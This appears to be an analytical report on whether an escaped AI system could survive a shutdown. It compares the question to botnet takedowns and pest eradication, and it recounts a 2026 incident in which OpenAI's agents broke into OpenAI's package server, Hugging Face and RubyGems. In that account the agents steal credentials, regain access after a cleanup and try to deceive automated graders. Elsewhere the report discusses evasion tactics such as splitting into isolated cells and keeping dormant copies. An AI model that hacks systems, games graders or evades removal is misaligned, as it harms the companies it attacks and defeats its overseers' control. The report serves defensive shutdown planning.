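Two other operations in 2026 were broader. In March, the United States, Germany and Canada acted against the infrastructure of four botnets, including Kimwolf, the network of television boxes. Most of the infected devices were household and office equipment such as webcams and recorders, according to Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*. In June, police acted against three criminal malware services and froze money as well as servers, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*. One of these services was StealC, a rival that Lumma's customers had moved to the previous autumn.

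### What remained and what returned

The table leaves out the 2026 cases because their outcomes are still unclear.

| | TrickBot | Emotet | Gameover Zeus | Glupteba | Lumma Stealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of takedown | October 2020 | January 2021 | May 2014 | December 2021 | May 2025 |
| Servers or channels lost | 94% of known servers | Apparently all | Main and fallback channels | Many; blockchain channel survived | Main server erased; about 2,300 addresses |
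| Operators left | Yes | Yes, despite two arrests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funds left | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Code left | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infected machines left | Many | None after April 2021 | Almost none | Some | Contact cut |
| Allies left | Other gangs | TrickBot | Two other botnets | Paid distributors | Customers and other malware |
| First return | Within days | After almost ten months | After six weeks | After six months | Within days |
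| Later size | Most common malware by May 2021 | 130,000 machines, from 1.6 million | A fraction of the original | 78% fewer machines after a year | Usual level within about two months |

The share of a botnet's servers that is seized is a poor predictor of its recovery. Microsoft's partners disabled 94% of TrickBot's known servers, but seven months later TrickBot was the most common malware on Check Point's list. Emotet, Gameover Zeus and Lumma each appear to have lost all or nearly all of their command infrastructure, and they returned after anywhere from a few days to almost ten months.

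What each botnet kept after its takedown is a better guide to how large it became again. Emotet and Gameover Zeus lost nearly all their infected machines and came back much smaller. TrickBot kept many of its machines and recovered, while Lumma kept its customers and was soon attacking as many accounts as before. Glupteba was an exception, since it kept some machines and a way to reach them but still lost most of its size. What remained does not explain how quickly the botnets returned. The operators of Emotet and Gameover Zeus both still had code and allies but hardly any machines, yet Gameover Zeus returned in six weeks and Emotet took almost ten months, which may simply reflect different choices by their operators.

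Five cases can't prove any of this. They are well known partly because the botnets came back, and a takedown that worked completely would have produced fewer reports. Once a botnet has returned, it is also easy to find some surviving part that seems to explain the return. The companies also measured size differently. Lumen counted machines, Trend Micro counted targeted accounts, and Check Point counted victims among the systems it could see. Nobody has published how much money the groups had left, so we can't tell from these cases whether freezing it would have helped.

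Predictions made at the time are stronger evidence, because nobody could fit them to the outcome. Google expected Glupteba's operators to fall back on the blockchain, and they did. The researcher who expected Emotet to struggle because police had taken its backups was partly right, but Emotet returned through an allied network that police had not taken. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas in January 2021 that success often depends more on arresting and detaining the main people than on seizing infrastructure.

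All five groups kept their code and at least some of their operators, so comparing them cannot test Fokker's view. The Lumma case does allow a comparison. Seizing Lumma's addresses and erasing its server caused a slight dip in activity, whereas exposing its alleged leaders caused a marked decline, even though nobody arrested them. Activity recovered both times.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

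Infected machines in a botnet cannot replace a criminal who is in prison. If nobody else can run the code, the operators are therefore a siphon on their own, meaning that once they are all removed, nothing left in the botnet can replace them. A capable AI system does not need human operators, because every running copy could rent servers, change channels and find allies. To remove the operators, defenders would have to remove every running copy and prevent anyone from starting another. A file of weights is also much easier to duplicate than a skilled criminal, and publicly naming it has no deterrent effect.

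Hardware requirements give defenders an advantage against AI systems that they didn't have against Emotet. Emotet could run on ordinary Windows computers, so TrickBot's network of such machines was enough to restart it. Few of those machines could run a capable AI model, just as few in the Toronto worm experiment could. An AI system with an ally like TrickBot might gain stolen passwords and money from it, but would probably still have to find most of its compute elsewhere.

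Several of the takedowns also relied on infected computers running commands from whoever controlled their communication channel. Computers infected with Emotet installed the police file because it came from the usual server, and Gameover Zeus machines accepted a false list of neighbours. A copy of an AI system that has its own weights can continue without instructions, so taking over its communication channel would stop it from coordinating with other copies but not from running. Copies that depend on a shared model are more like a botnet because they can't run without that model.

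The defenders' aims were limited as well. Microsoft wanted to protect an election, and Google acknowledged when it announced its action against Glupteba that it might not stop the botnet completely. Governments facing an escaped AI system might keep up the pressure for much longer and accept far more disruption, in which case recovery would be harder for the AI system than it was for the botnets. On the other hand, botnets are businesses, and a gang without customers has little reason to continue. Lumma's customers left when its leaders' names became public. An AI system trying to keep running for some purpose other than profit would not have that reason to give up.

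## Holdings that investigators fail to find

Microsoft and its partners disabled 94% of the TrickBot servers they knew about. If there were others, they disabled a smaller share of the total.

Defenders facing an AI system would have the same problem. In the worked example, a removal is final only if it empties a siphon, a set of holdings that nothing outside it can refill. Seizing every server and arresting the ally would do that. But a second ally who was not on the defenders' list could use the money in the wallet to rent a new server, and the system would be running again if a copy of the weights survived. The list therefore has to cover every member of at least one siphon, though not everything the system holds.

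### Correct lists and complete lists

Investigators can check that everything on a list of holdings exists. If the list has 40 servers, they can contact the owners of all 40. They can't check that the list is complete in the same way, because a missing holding could be anywhere they haven't looked. Missing a holding is also the more serious error, since it may allow the system to come back, while listing a server that doesn't exist only wastes a few hours of investigators' time.

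Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, mostly inspected what governments declared. After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites.

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities that October. The agency's member states had asked it to verify that the list was complete. Measuring the declared uranium could not show whether any had been left out, so inspectors also went through years of operating records from the plant that had made South Africa's highly enriched uranium. They worked out how much the plant could have produced and compared that with the declaration. The figures did not match at first, and inspectors had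 to do more work on the records to reconcile them.

In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The uranium from the weapons was already part of the declared stock, but the IAEA brought in weapons specialists and extended its checks to the former weapons programme. Later that year it reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors could hardly have concluded more, since no search can prove that nothing is hidden.

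An AI system's holdings would be harder to check than South Africa's uranium, for two reasons. South Africa wanted the inspectors to believe it, so it opened its sites and records to them. Uranium is also difficult to produce and impossible to copy, so the amount of material that went into the plant limited how much could have come out. Defenders could do similar accounting for money by subtracting what a system had spent from what it had earned, but they could not do it for weights, because copying a file uses up almost nothing.

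### What OpenAI's agents held

The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is a rare case in which two companies had to work out what a group of AI agents had acquired and then take it away. The agents were separate runs of OpenAI's models, and they shared what they found on an improvised message board. They were pursuing a result on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, rather than survival. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were looking for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might store. In its later technical report, OpenAI said that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

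The table lists the main holdings, with dates from the two companies' reports and from outside researchers.

| Holding | Agents used it from | Who found it, and when | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board on OpenAI's internal package server | 12 May | One OpenAI team, around 26 May | Cleared 5–6 July; back on 8 July; disabled 20 July |
| Two Hugging Face users' accounts | 13 May | Outside researcher, September | Not stated |
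| Administrator access to the package server | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | 5 July; regained 13 July; 22 accounts removed 20 July |
| Storage account at an unnamed company | 9 July | OpenAI, 19–20 July | Removal of public files began at about the same time |
| 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | 10 July | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hugging Face's servers and internal credentials | 11 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | Under way by 16 July |
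| Four accounts on other services, probably including the storage account | July | OpenAI, disclosed 28 July | OpenAI was notifying the services |

The first attempt at removal came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overloaded the package server, which supplied software to programs under test. OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised account with lasting access. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early the next day. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that this also cleared the message board, which the responders did not know existed. Another OpenAI team had seen activity on the board in May, but that information had not reached the responders.

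OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and it resumed its tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents regained access to the internet and set up another message board in a different way. These were new agents running a model trained while the earlier message board was in use, so this didn't depend on any agent surviving the clean-up. It resembles reacquisition, but the agents were a new supply from outside, like the repeated escapes in Cadotte's model.

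Over the next five days, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that an automated system using a language model had connected several warning signs. The company rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had taken, and began replacing others as a precaution. It still did not know which model had powered the attack.

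OpenAI received an alert about its systems on 19 July. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the storage account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the same storage account in its own investigation. This overlap helped the two companies work out that they were investigating the same incident.

### What turned up later

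OpenAI did not find everything in July, even on its own machines. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of models behind the incident was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from that family, which had been receiving little traffic. The checkpoint was missing from the company's list of its own models, and the agents had not hidden it.

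On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. They had also used a few more accounts in other evaluations.

Three days later, the security company HiddenLayer published *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an inventory of two public repositories where the agents had left tools and stolen data. The researchers listed 544 objects and retrieved 510. Their list may be nearly complete for these repositories, but the uploads covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Many of the files were encrypted, so the researchers could not tell what was in them.

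An independent review also had limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises, covering events between 26 June and 13 July. METR (2026), which employs two of the three reviewers, acknowledged that the data missed some activity related to the attack. The reviewers had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

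Activity from May therefore fell outside the review, and outsiders found some of it. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems staff stopped the uploads by suspending new registrations and removed more than 500 malicious packages, but they did not know who was behind them. Agents published five more packages later in May and another 83 on 18 June. The attribution came in September, although hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names.

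The same month, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face and used them to probe its servers as early as 13 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that neither he nor OpenAI found any link to the July intrusion, and that there was no evidence the probing had succeeded. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the 13 May event. That report described an agent using one exposed credential to look for a file, but the researchers thought the activity went further.

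It is hard to tell from outside how much of this OpenAI failed to find and how much it found but did not disclose. Willison's blog post about the researchers' findings, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), raised both possibilities for the RubyGems attack. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after outsiders had found the evidence. If so, the company missed a large operation for four months.

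OpenAI's investigators owned the machines the agents ran on and had records of the agents' reasoning, advantages they would not have with an escaped system. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to deceive the automated graders. A system trying to survive would have a reason to hide its holdings. It might also acquire fewer of them and attract less attention than the July agents, which often repeated one another's work and overloaded the server they depended on.

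### Estimating how many are missing

Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. They then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

Suppose two teams separately audit an AI system's holdings. The first team finds 40, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team has therefore found 24 of the first team's 40 holdings, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the system's holdings, then its 30 are 60% of the total, which must be 50:

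N = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Between them, the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different holdings, so about four are missing. With numbers this small, the number missing could plausibly be anything from none to about nine, even if all the assumptions hold.

The most important assumption is that a holding's chance of appearing on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. Holdings that neither team can find violate this assumption. Suppose the system has another 20 holdings in a country where neither team can search. The teams still find 40 and 30 holdings, with 24 in common. The formula still gives 50, although the true total is now 70, and the teams could not detect the error from their lists.

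Holdings that are merely hard to find also make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 holdings, and each team finds 80% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 45 holdings and about 32.5 are on both lists, which gives an estimate of about 62. The lists overlap heavily because both consist mostly of easy holdings. Together the teams have found about 57 or 58 of the 100, but the low estimate makes it look as if they have found nearly all of them.

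If the teams divide up the work, so that one searches only cloud accounts and the other searches only for human allies, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will instead be far too high. Defenders would then at least keep looking, whereas they might stop if the estimate were too low. Underestimates are probably more common, because teams tend to search the same logs and overlook the same places. The estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum.

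The formula would not work on the lists that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared in July. Each company mostly searched its own systems, so a small overlap would not have meant that many holdings were missing. The accounts used in May illustrate the other problem. The independent review could not have found them because it only covered the period from 26 June onward. A second audit is most useful if it has the same scope as the first but uses different evidence, as the outside researchers did when they searched public records.

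Defenders could also test their search by planting fake holdings. If a search team finds 18 of 20 planted accounts without being told where they are, it probably finds roughly 90% of similar real ones. The test does not measure how well the team finds kinds of holdings that nobody thought to plant.

### What leaves traces

Running an AI model takes resources, and somebody usually keeps a record of them. A rented server generates a bill. A server with eight data-centre GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, which would stand out in a house but not in a data centre. Copies that communicate with one another or with a shared model produce network traffic, and logging in to an account usually leaves a record. In the 2026 incident, heavy traffic led OpenAI to the compromised package server on 5 July, and unusual activity involving accounts and permissions set off the alert on 19 July.

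Records of an AI system's holdings are often scattered among companies that do not know what to look for. A cloud provider may have a bill for every server an AI system rents, but no indication that the customer is an AI system. Investigators also have to recognise the evidence when they see it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed its emergency response.

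Some holdings leave few traces or none:

- Stored weights use no power if they are on a disconnected disk, and a copy on a rented server looks like any other large file. The transfer may have left a record, but companies often delete network logs after a few months.
- A dormant account may show nothing after its first login. If the system has stolen a real person's credential, there is not even a suspicious new account, because the owner opened it and may still be using it.
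- An undeclared ally may have exchanged a few messages with the system months ago and done nothing since.

A search based on bills, power use, network traffic and logins will therefore find active holdings much more easily than inactive ones. The holdings left after a successful search are likely to be mostly inactive.

### When a dormant holding matters

A dormant holding, one that nothing is currently using, cannot help an AI system until someone or something reactivates it. That could be a surviving copy, an ally, an automatic process such as a scheduled restart, or a stranger who happens to find it. A forgotten wallet is therefore harmless on its own, but not if defenders have also missed an ally who has its key. Defenders should worry most about overlooking several holdings that can be used together.

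In the 2026 incident, a dormant holding came back into use. On 13 July, agents stole a key that could create administrator credentials for OpenAI's package server. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the encrypted key, and what was needed to decrypt it, where earlier agents had left them, in a part of the server that anyone with access could read. They used the key to regain administrator access. They could create a new credential whenever they wanted one, so they did not need to keep a program of their own running on the server.

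Nobody had to plan this for it to work. One group of agents had stolen the key and another reactivated it, and both were trying to pass tests. A search for running programs could have missed the key because it was only stored data. But the key was useful only while OpenAI kept starting agents that could reach the server. Once OpenAI stopped the tests and cut off that access, any similar material still on the server was much less dangerous.

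Strangers could have reactivated some of the other holdings. The repositories that HiddenLayer examined were public throughout the campaign, so anyone could have copied the credentials in them. One cloud credential expired about six hours after it was issued, but a database credential would work until somebody changed it. OpenAI also found that the agents had obtained one-year access tokens for the package server, though they later tried and failed to use them to gain administrator access.

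Defenders can cancel stolen credentials like these without finding them, by replacing every password and key for a system. Hugging Face did this in part when it replaced other credentials as a precaution. The method works only for holdings that depend on something the defenders control. They cannot make a stored copy of the weights expire, or change what an ally knows.

The danger from such copies depends on how likely somebody is to start one and how long defenders must worry about it. Suppose the four holdings missing from the two teams' lists are all stored copies, and each has a 5% chance per year of being restarted, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is restarted is about 19% in the first year and 87% over ten years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual rate, which would depend on how many people knew where a copy was, whether they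 wanted the system back, and how expensive it was to run.

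## Whether surviving a shutdown makes a position irreversible

A stored copy that somebody restarts after nine years has survived the shutdown. By then it would have no servers or money, and its abilities would be nine years out of date. Whether such a position counts as irreversible depends on which outcome people have in mind:

- **Survival:** at least one copy remains that somebody or something can start again.
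- **Recovery:** the system regains roughly the scale it had before the shutdown.
- **Decisive power:** people can no longer keep the system from becoming powerful enough to impose its aims on everyone else.

By the definition used so far, a position is irreversible only if the system can recover what it lost or an equivalent. Many warnings about escaped AI rely on survival, which is easier to establish than recovery, although people fear decisive power most.

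### How far the replacement of holdings goes

A siphon is a set of holdings that nothing outside it can refill. Unless defenders empty one, the system can regain at least some of every kind of holding it lost, which is enough for it to survive. The siphon model does not include amounts, so it does not show how much the system regains.

To be likely to recover, the system also has to add servers faster than defenders remove them. Suppose it had 50 servers and a sweep missed two of them. Each server adds new ones at a rate of 0.12 per day, as in the earlier birth-death examples, and defenders keep removing servers after the sweep. The table gives the chance that the system gets back to 50 servers before it loses its last one.

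| Removal rate per day after the sweep | Chance of regaining 50 servers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.10 | 31% |
| 0.12 | 4% |
| 0.15 | about 1 in 125,000 |

The system survives the sweep in all four cases, but recovery is likely only in the top row. At a removal rate of 0.10, it still adds servers faster than defenders remove them, but when it starts with only two, chance losses usually eliminate it. Stored copies improve the odds because each restart is another chance to recover. Three separate attempts, each starting from two servers, raise the chance of recovery from 31% to about 67%.

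Decisive power requires much more than surviving a shutdown. An AI system has to keep growing well past its former size and stay capable enough to compete with its opponents' models, while governments take stronger measures against it. Being able to replace a lost server does not show that it could do either.

### Why survival alone might be alarming

Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, as warning that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. A simple calculation supports his point about survival. If a system had 1,000 copies and defenders had an independent 99.9% chance of finding each one, they would find all of them only 37% of the time.

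Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, thought Palisade's results might look far less frightening in a real company network with even a medium level of monitoring. His objection is about how easily a system could spread to thousands of computers. If a system did spread that far, defenders would still have to find every copy.

Grey and Segerie include adaptation to countermeasures in the threshold they call a possible "point of no return". Surviving a shutdown is more worrying if the copies can adapt. If copies differ, those that hide better will tend to leave more successors. Each time defenders remove the conspicuous copies, the remaining population is harder to find. Over many generations, copies that put their own survival ahead of their original task could come to dominate, even though nobody trained them to.

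Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studies evolution in software, experimented with simple programs that copied themselves with mutations. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Programs that stopped copying under test conditions but copied quickly everywhere else came to dominate.

Selection needs variation, though, and copies of a weights file are normally identical. They could still differ through their notes, settings or further training, and in Anthropic's setup test, later generations did better with notes from earlier ones. But selection is very slow compared with deliberate engineering. A population that improved only through selection might need years, giving defenders time to reduce it or wipe it out. Hobbyists could unintentionally speed this up, since many work on making open-weight models run on weaker hardware.

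### Growth makes a system easier to find

Sceptics in the online debate about autonomous replication mostly accept that a few copies might survive, but they doubt that the system could grow large, because a larger operation is easier to detect. A system that spends millions of dollars on compute has suppliers, payments and perhaps victims, all of which police can investigate. Sceptics also think it is easier to stop a system from buying compute than to stop the crimes that pay for it. Fraud can come from anywhere, but most powerful servers belong to companies that governments can regulate.

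Legal work might not pay for growth either. Companies can run similar agents openly, and competition between them should push the price of an agent's work towards the cost of its compute. Suppose an hour of compute costs these companies $1.00 and they charge $1.05 for the work. An escaped system that charges the same but pays $1.20 an hour to a host that doesn't check who its customers are would lose 15 cents an hour. It could avoid the loss by stealing money or compute, but that would give investigators more to look for.

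Others reply that cutting off compute is harder than it sounds. Powerful chips are spread around the world, and some hosts have rented out servers with eight data-centre GPUs without checking the customer's identity. An AI system could recruit people to buy chips in shops or set up fake start-ups. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep lax ones to attract business.

A careful system could also divide itself into separate cells. Suppose that it has 500 servers, each with a 1% chance per month of attracting an investigation, and that investigating one server exposes every server linked to it. If all 500 are linked, the system has a 0.7% chance of going undiscovered for a month. If they are divided into 50 unconnected cells of ten, each cell has a 90% chance, and on average about 45 cells remain undiscovered after a month.

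Isolated cells would be hard to eliminate, but they would have to communicate to work together, and communicating would link them again. Fifty isolated groups of ten servers could each earn money or start new cells, but they could not combine their chips to train a large model. Splitting up therefore helps a system survive, and perhaps recover, but makes decisive power harder to reach. Even people who make this argument generally claim only that escaped systems of roughly human ability would be hard to shut down completely. They do not expect such systems to acquire as many chips as a large AI company.

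### Survivors fall behind

The AI models that are hardest to shut down are also much weaker than the leading ones. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and switch them off. The small models that Zhou and Freeman expect to spread on household devices have at most 30 billion parameters, less than 1% as many. A network of two million television boxes would have about as much computing power as 40 data-centre GPUs, and a leading developer has thousands of times that much.

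An escaped leading model might be able to run on rented servers instead of television boxes. At four bits per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 2.5 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about five servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. Those 40 GPUs would be close enough together to run the model at a useful speed. But training a better successor takes far more compute than running an existing model, so the system would still fall behind unless it found some other way to improve.

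A surviving copy might not need to do its own research to improve. Better algorithms let the same hardware run more capable models, and developers keep releasing stronger open-weight models that the copy could download. A copy good enough at hacking could also try to steal newer weights from a leading laboratory.

Open releases also help defenders, so they do not necessarily close the gap between an escaped system and its opponents. But even a system far behind defenders' models would be a serious threat if it could disable hospitals' computers, unless defenders had used their much better models to protect the hospitals. The argument that survivors fall behind is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that they could gain decisive power than to doubt that they could do serious harm.

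A system that switched to downloaded weights might also stop pursuing its original aims. The new model would have whatever tendencies its developer had trained into it. A misaligned system that wanted its successor to share its aims would face the alignment problem, which human researchers have not solved. It could leave written instructions, but the new model might ignore them.

If governments paused AI development, the leading laboratories would stop advancing while escaped systems might continue to improve. Sceptics reply, plausibly, that governments able to enforce a pause could also restrict the compute available to escaped systems. That would be harder, however, because a company's project needs employees and offices, which inspectors can find, and an autonomous system may have neither. Surviving systems could therefore make a pause less reliable even if they were far from having decisive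 power.

### When one holding or one act is enough

The claim that no single holding decides whether a position is irreversible assumes that defenders can take any holding away. That assumption would fail if an AI system controlled a country's armed forces, because it could use them against anyone who tried to take control back. It would not need a second army or a way to acquire one.

Control of an army usually depends on the obedience of many people. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of autonomous weapons under one command key would be much closer to a single holding, because it would have no soldiers who could refuse an order.

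Control of the defenders' own tools could also be decisive. If every emergency shut-off at the major cloud providers relied on the same administrator credentials, a system that obtained them might lock everyone else out. It would then be safe on those providers' servers for as long as the lockout lasted, even if it had only one copy and no money.

Some sceptics of autonomous replication worry more about AI systems subverting important institutions than about escaped copies surviving outside them. Companies already give AI agents access to sensitive work, which can include developing new models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it is plausible that these agents were both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment",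 meaning a group of agents that operates on its own without any person knowing about it. Such a deployment would be far from controlling a company, but it would start with much better access to valuable holdings than a copy on a television box would have.

A single act can also have permanent effects even if the system then loses its position. Suppose an AI system releases an engineered disease and people delete every copy of the system an hour later. The disease would keep spreading. Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes, which allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Their distinction concerns what happens to people, and an AI system could cause irreversible harm without having an irreversible position.

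The claim that no single holding is decisive is therefore too broad. It is more plausible for systems like the one in the opening example, where defenders could take away any of the money, servers or allies they found.

### Positions that people could revoke but don't

People might also leave a system running because they depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that their control weakens. In a passive scenario, a system does not need hidden copies or its own money to keep running, because its users keep paying for its servers when they think switching it off would be worse.

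Waiting can make such a position harder to reverse. Suppose a hospital group's scheduling system causes $4 million of harm a year. Replacing it would cost $10 million today, and the cost rises by half every year as staff forget how to work without it. Managers who look three years ahead would replace it now, because that would prevent $12 million of harm. If they waited a year, they would keep the system, because replacing it would cost $15 million and still prevent only $12 million of harm over the next three years.

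Grey and Segerie use the term "enfeeblement" for people's growing dependence on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. This dependence is especially hard to reverse because it removes the most obvious substitute for the AI, people doing the work themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that the importance of the process a system works in, such as running an energy grid, affects how severe a loss of control could be. It also affects how much harm revocation could do, since switching off a grid's control system without a replacement could cause a blackout.

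Dependence protects a system only while people think removing it would be too disruptive. An obvious disaster could change their minds, and a good substitute would make removal less disruptive. OpenAI's second retirement of GPT-4o went ahead after users had had six more months to adjust. Dependence on a chatbot is much easier to end than dependence on a power grid, so this case is weak evidence of how long it would take to replace a system that runs a grid.

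People may also fail to act because an escaped system seems harmless. If it pays its bills and causes no visible damage, a government might see little reason to fund a long international search. The system would then have more time to grow or change before anyone seriously tried to remove it. Sceptics who expect escaped systems to be constantly pursued assume that governments will recognise the threat early, which is far from certain.

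### What has changed since February 2026

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence "remains large". By persistence they meant the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown. Models had trouble with identity checks, and they failed on longer tasks, often because they lost track of their progress or could not adapt to obstacles. In a loss-of-control scenario, a system would have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, which systems at the time could not do.

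The same assessment warned that these abilities were improving. The length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in a laboratory study a model had already copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers.

Later results have made parts of this judgement out of date. Palisade's agents broke into machines and installed working models there, and the Toronto worm ran for a week at a time in an isolated network. Identity checks are also less of an obstacle than they seemed, because a system that steals compute does not have to pass them. In the Hugging Face intrusion that followed, AI agents carried out a campaign lasting several days against a real company, although OpenAI supplied their compute throughout.

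*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking into systems and breaking out of containment, which have both already happened, from full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, Sourbut still considered full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, though perhaps near. The distinction helps explain why the Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence of persistence than it might appear. The agents broke out of their intended environment and into other companies' systems, but OpenAI could still stop them by ending its own tests.

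The gap that Bengio and colleagues described has therefore narrowed, especially for survival on poorly defended machines. But nobody has shown an AI system keeping itself running outside a laboratory while determined defenders try to remove it everywhere. Nobody has measured how quickly a system would add servers under those conditions either, so its chance of regaining its former size is unknown.

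## What a shutdown plan would have to do

Wildlife managers have long experience of trying to remove every member of a population that replaces its losses. Bomford and O'Brien (1995), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out six conditions for eradicating an introduced animal such as the goat or the rabbit. They consider three of them essential:

- Hunters remove animals faster than the population replaces them, however few are left.
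- No animals enter from outside.
- Every animal that can breed is at risk from some method of removal.

The other three conditions determine whether eradication is better than keeping numbers down indefinitely. Managers should be able to detect animals when few are left, the benefits should justify the cost, and the law and public opinion should allow the campaign.

When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, many people had tried to eradicate well-established introduced vertebrates from continents and nobody had succeeded, though campaigns on islands often had. They quote a colleague's warning that an eradication effort has failed if it kills only 99% of the population.

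### The conditions applied to an AI system

Removing things faster than they are replaced is hardest when few are left. On New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers less than 30 square kilometres, hunters took 12 years to remove the goats. The survivors of each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation also recovered, so the remaining goats had more to eat and their birth rate doubled. Finding and removing the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting.

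The surviving copies of an AI system could benefit in a similar way. If 50 copies share a wallet and defenders delete 40 without freezing the funds, each remaining copy has five times as much money to spend on servers. Defenders may therefore need to spend more as the number of known copies falls, even though funding is hardest to justify when the incident seems nearly over.

Even after a complete removal, the target can return. California counted 27 successful eradications of insects, but 15 were of the same fruit fly, which kept coming back. An AI system could return through published weights, a forgotten backup or a developer that loses another copy, so defenders have to close the original leak as well as remove what escaped. OpenAI's clean-up in early July 2026 failed in this way.

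Eradicating a pest usually takes several methods, because every breeding animal has to be put at risk. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, managers combined trapping, poison and trained dogs to remove the possums. Defenders facing an AI system would similarly need server owners to delete copies, hosting companies to close accounts and police to talk to the system's allies. A copy on a server in a country that refuses to help could survive, like an animal that never takes the bait. The plan would also have to cover copies on disconnected disks that an ally might plug in.

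Hunters looking for the last few goats sometimes fit one with a radio collar and release it, because it will join the others. Defenders could likewise leave one copy running and monitor it to find the rest. This method does not work on feral pigs, which are less sociable, and it would not work on copies that never contact one another.

An AI system on the open internet can spread further and faster than most animals, and in that respect it is harder to eradicate. British campaigns eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly, but a campaign against mink failed even though mink breed much more slowly. Bomford and O'Brien cite the explanation that mink travel further. A copy of an AI system can reach another continent in the time it takes to send a file. A system confined to one isolated cluster is more like an animal population on an island, because it has little opportunity to spread.

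The AI system is easier to eradicate in another respect. It needs machines that somebody powers and usually pays for, so defenders may be able to eliminate it without finding every copy.

### Preparing before an incident

A developer needs an inventory before anything goes wrong. For each model, it should record where the developer stores the weights, which accounts and credentials the model's agents can use, how much they can spend, who can cut off each of these at any hour, and what each depends on. OpenAI's list omitted a checkpoint that was still running after staff thought they had shut down the whole model family.

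Responders must also be able to cut off money, compute, credentials and copies separately. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server. Revoking a shared credential interrupts everyone who uses it, which gives staff a reason to hesitate. If each agent has its own credential, spending limit and server account, responders can stop one agent and leave the others running.

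A shutdown plan should have independent ways to revoke an AI system's access to each of its resources. If access to both compute and money depends on a single login service, an AI system that takes over that service could keep both.

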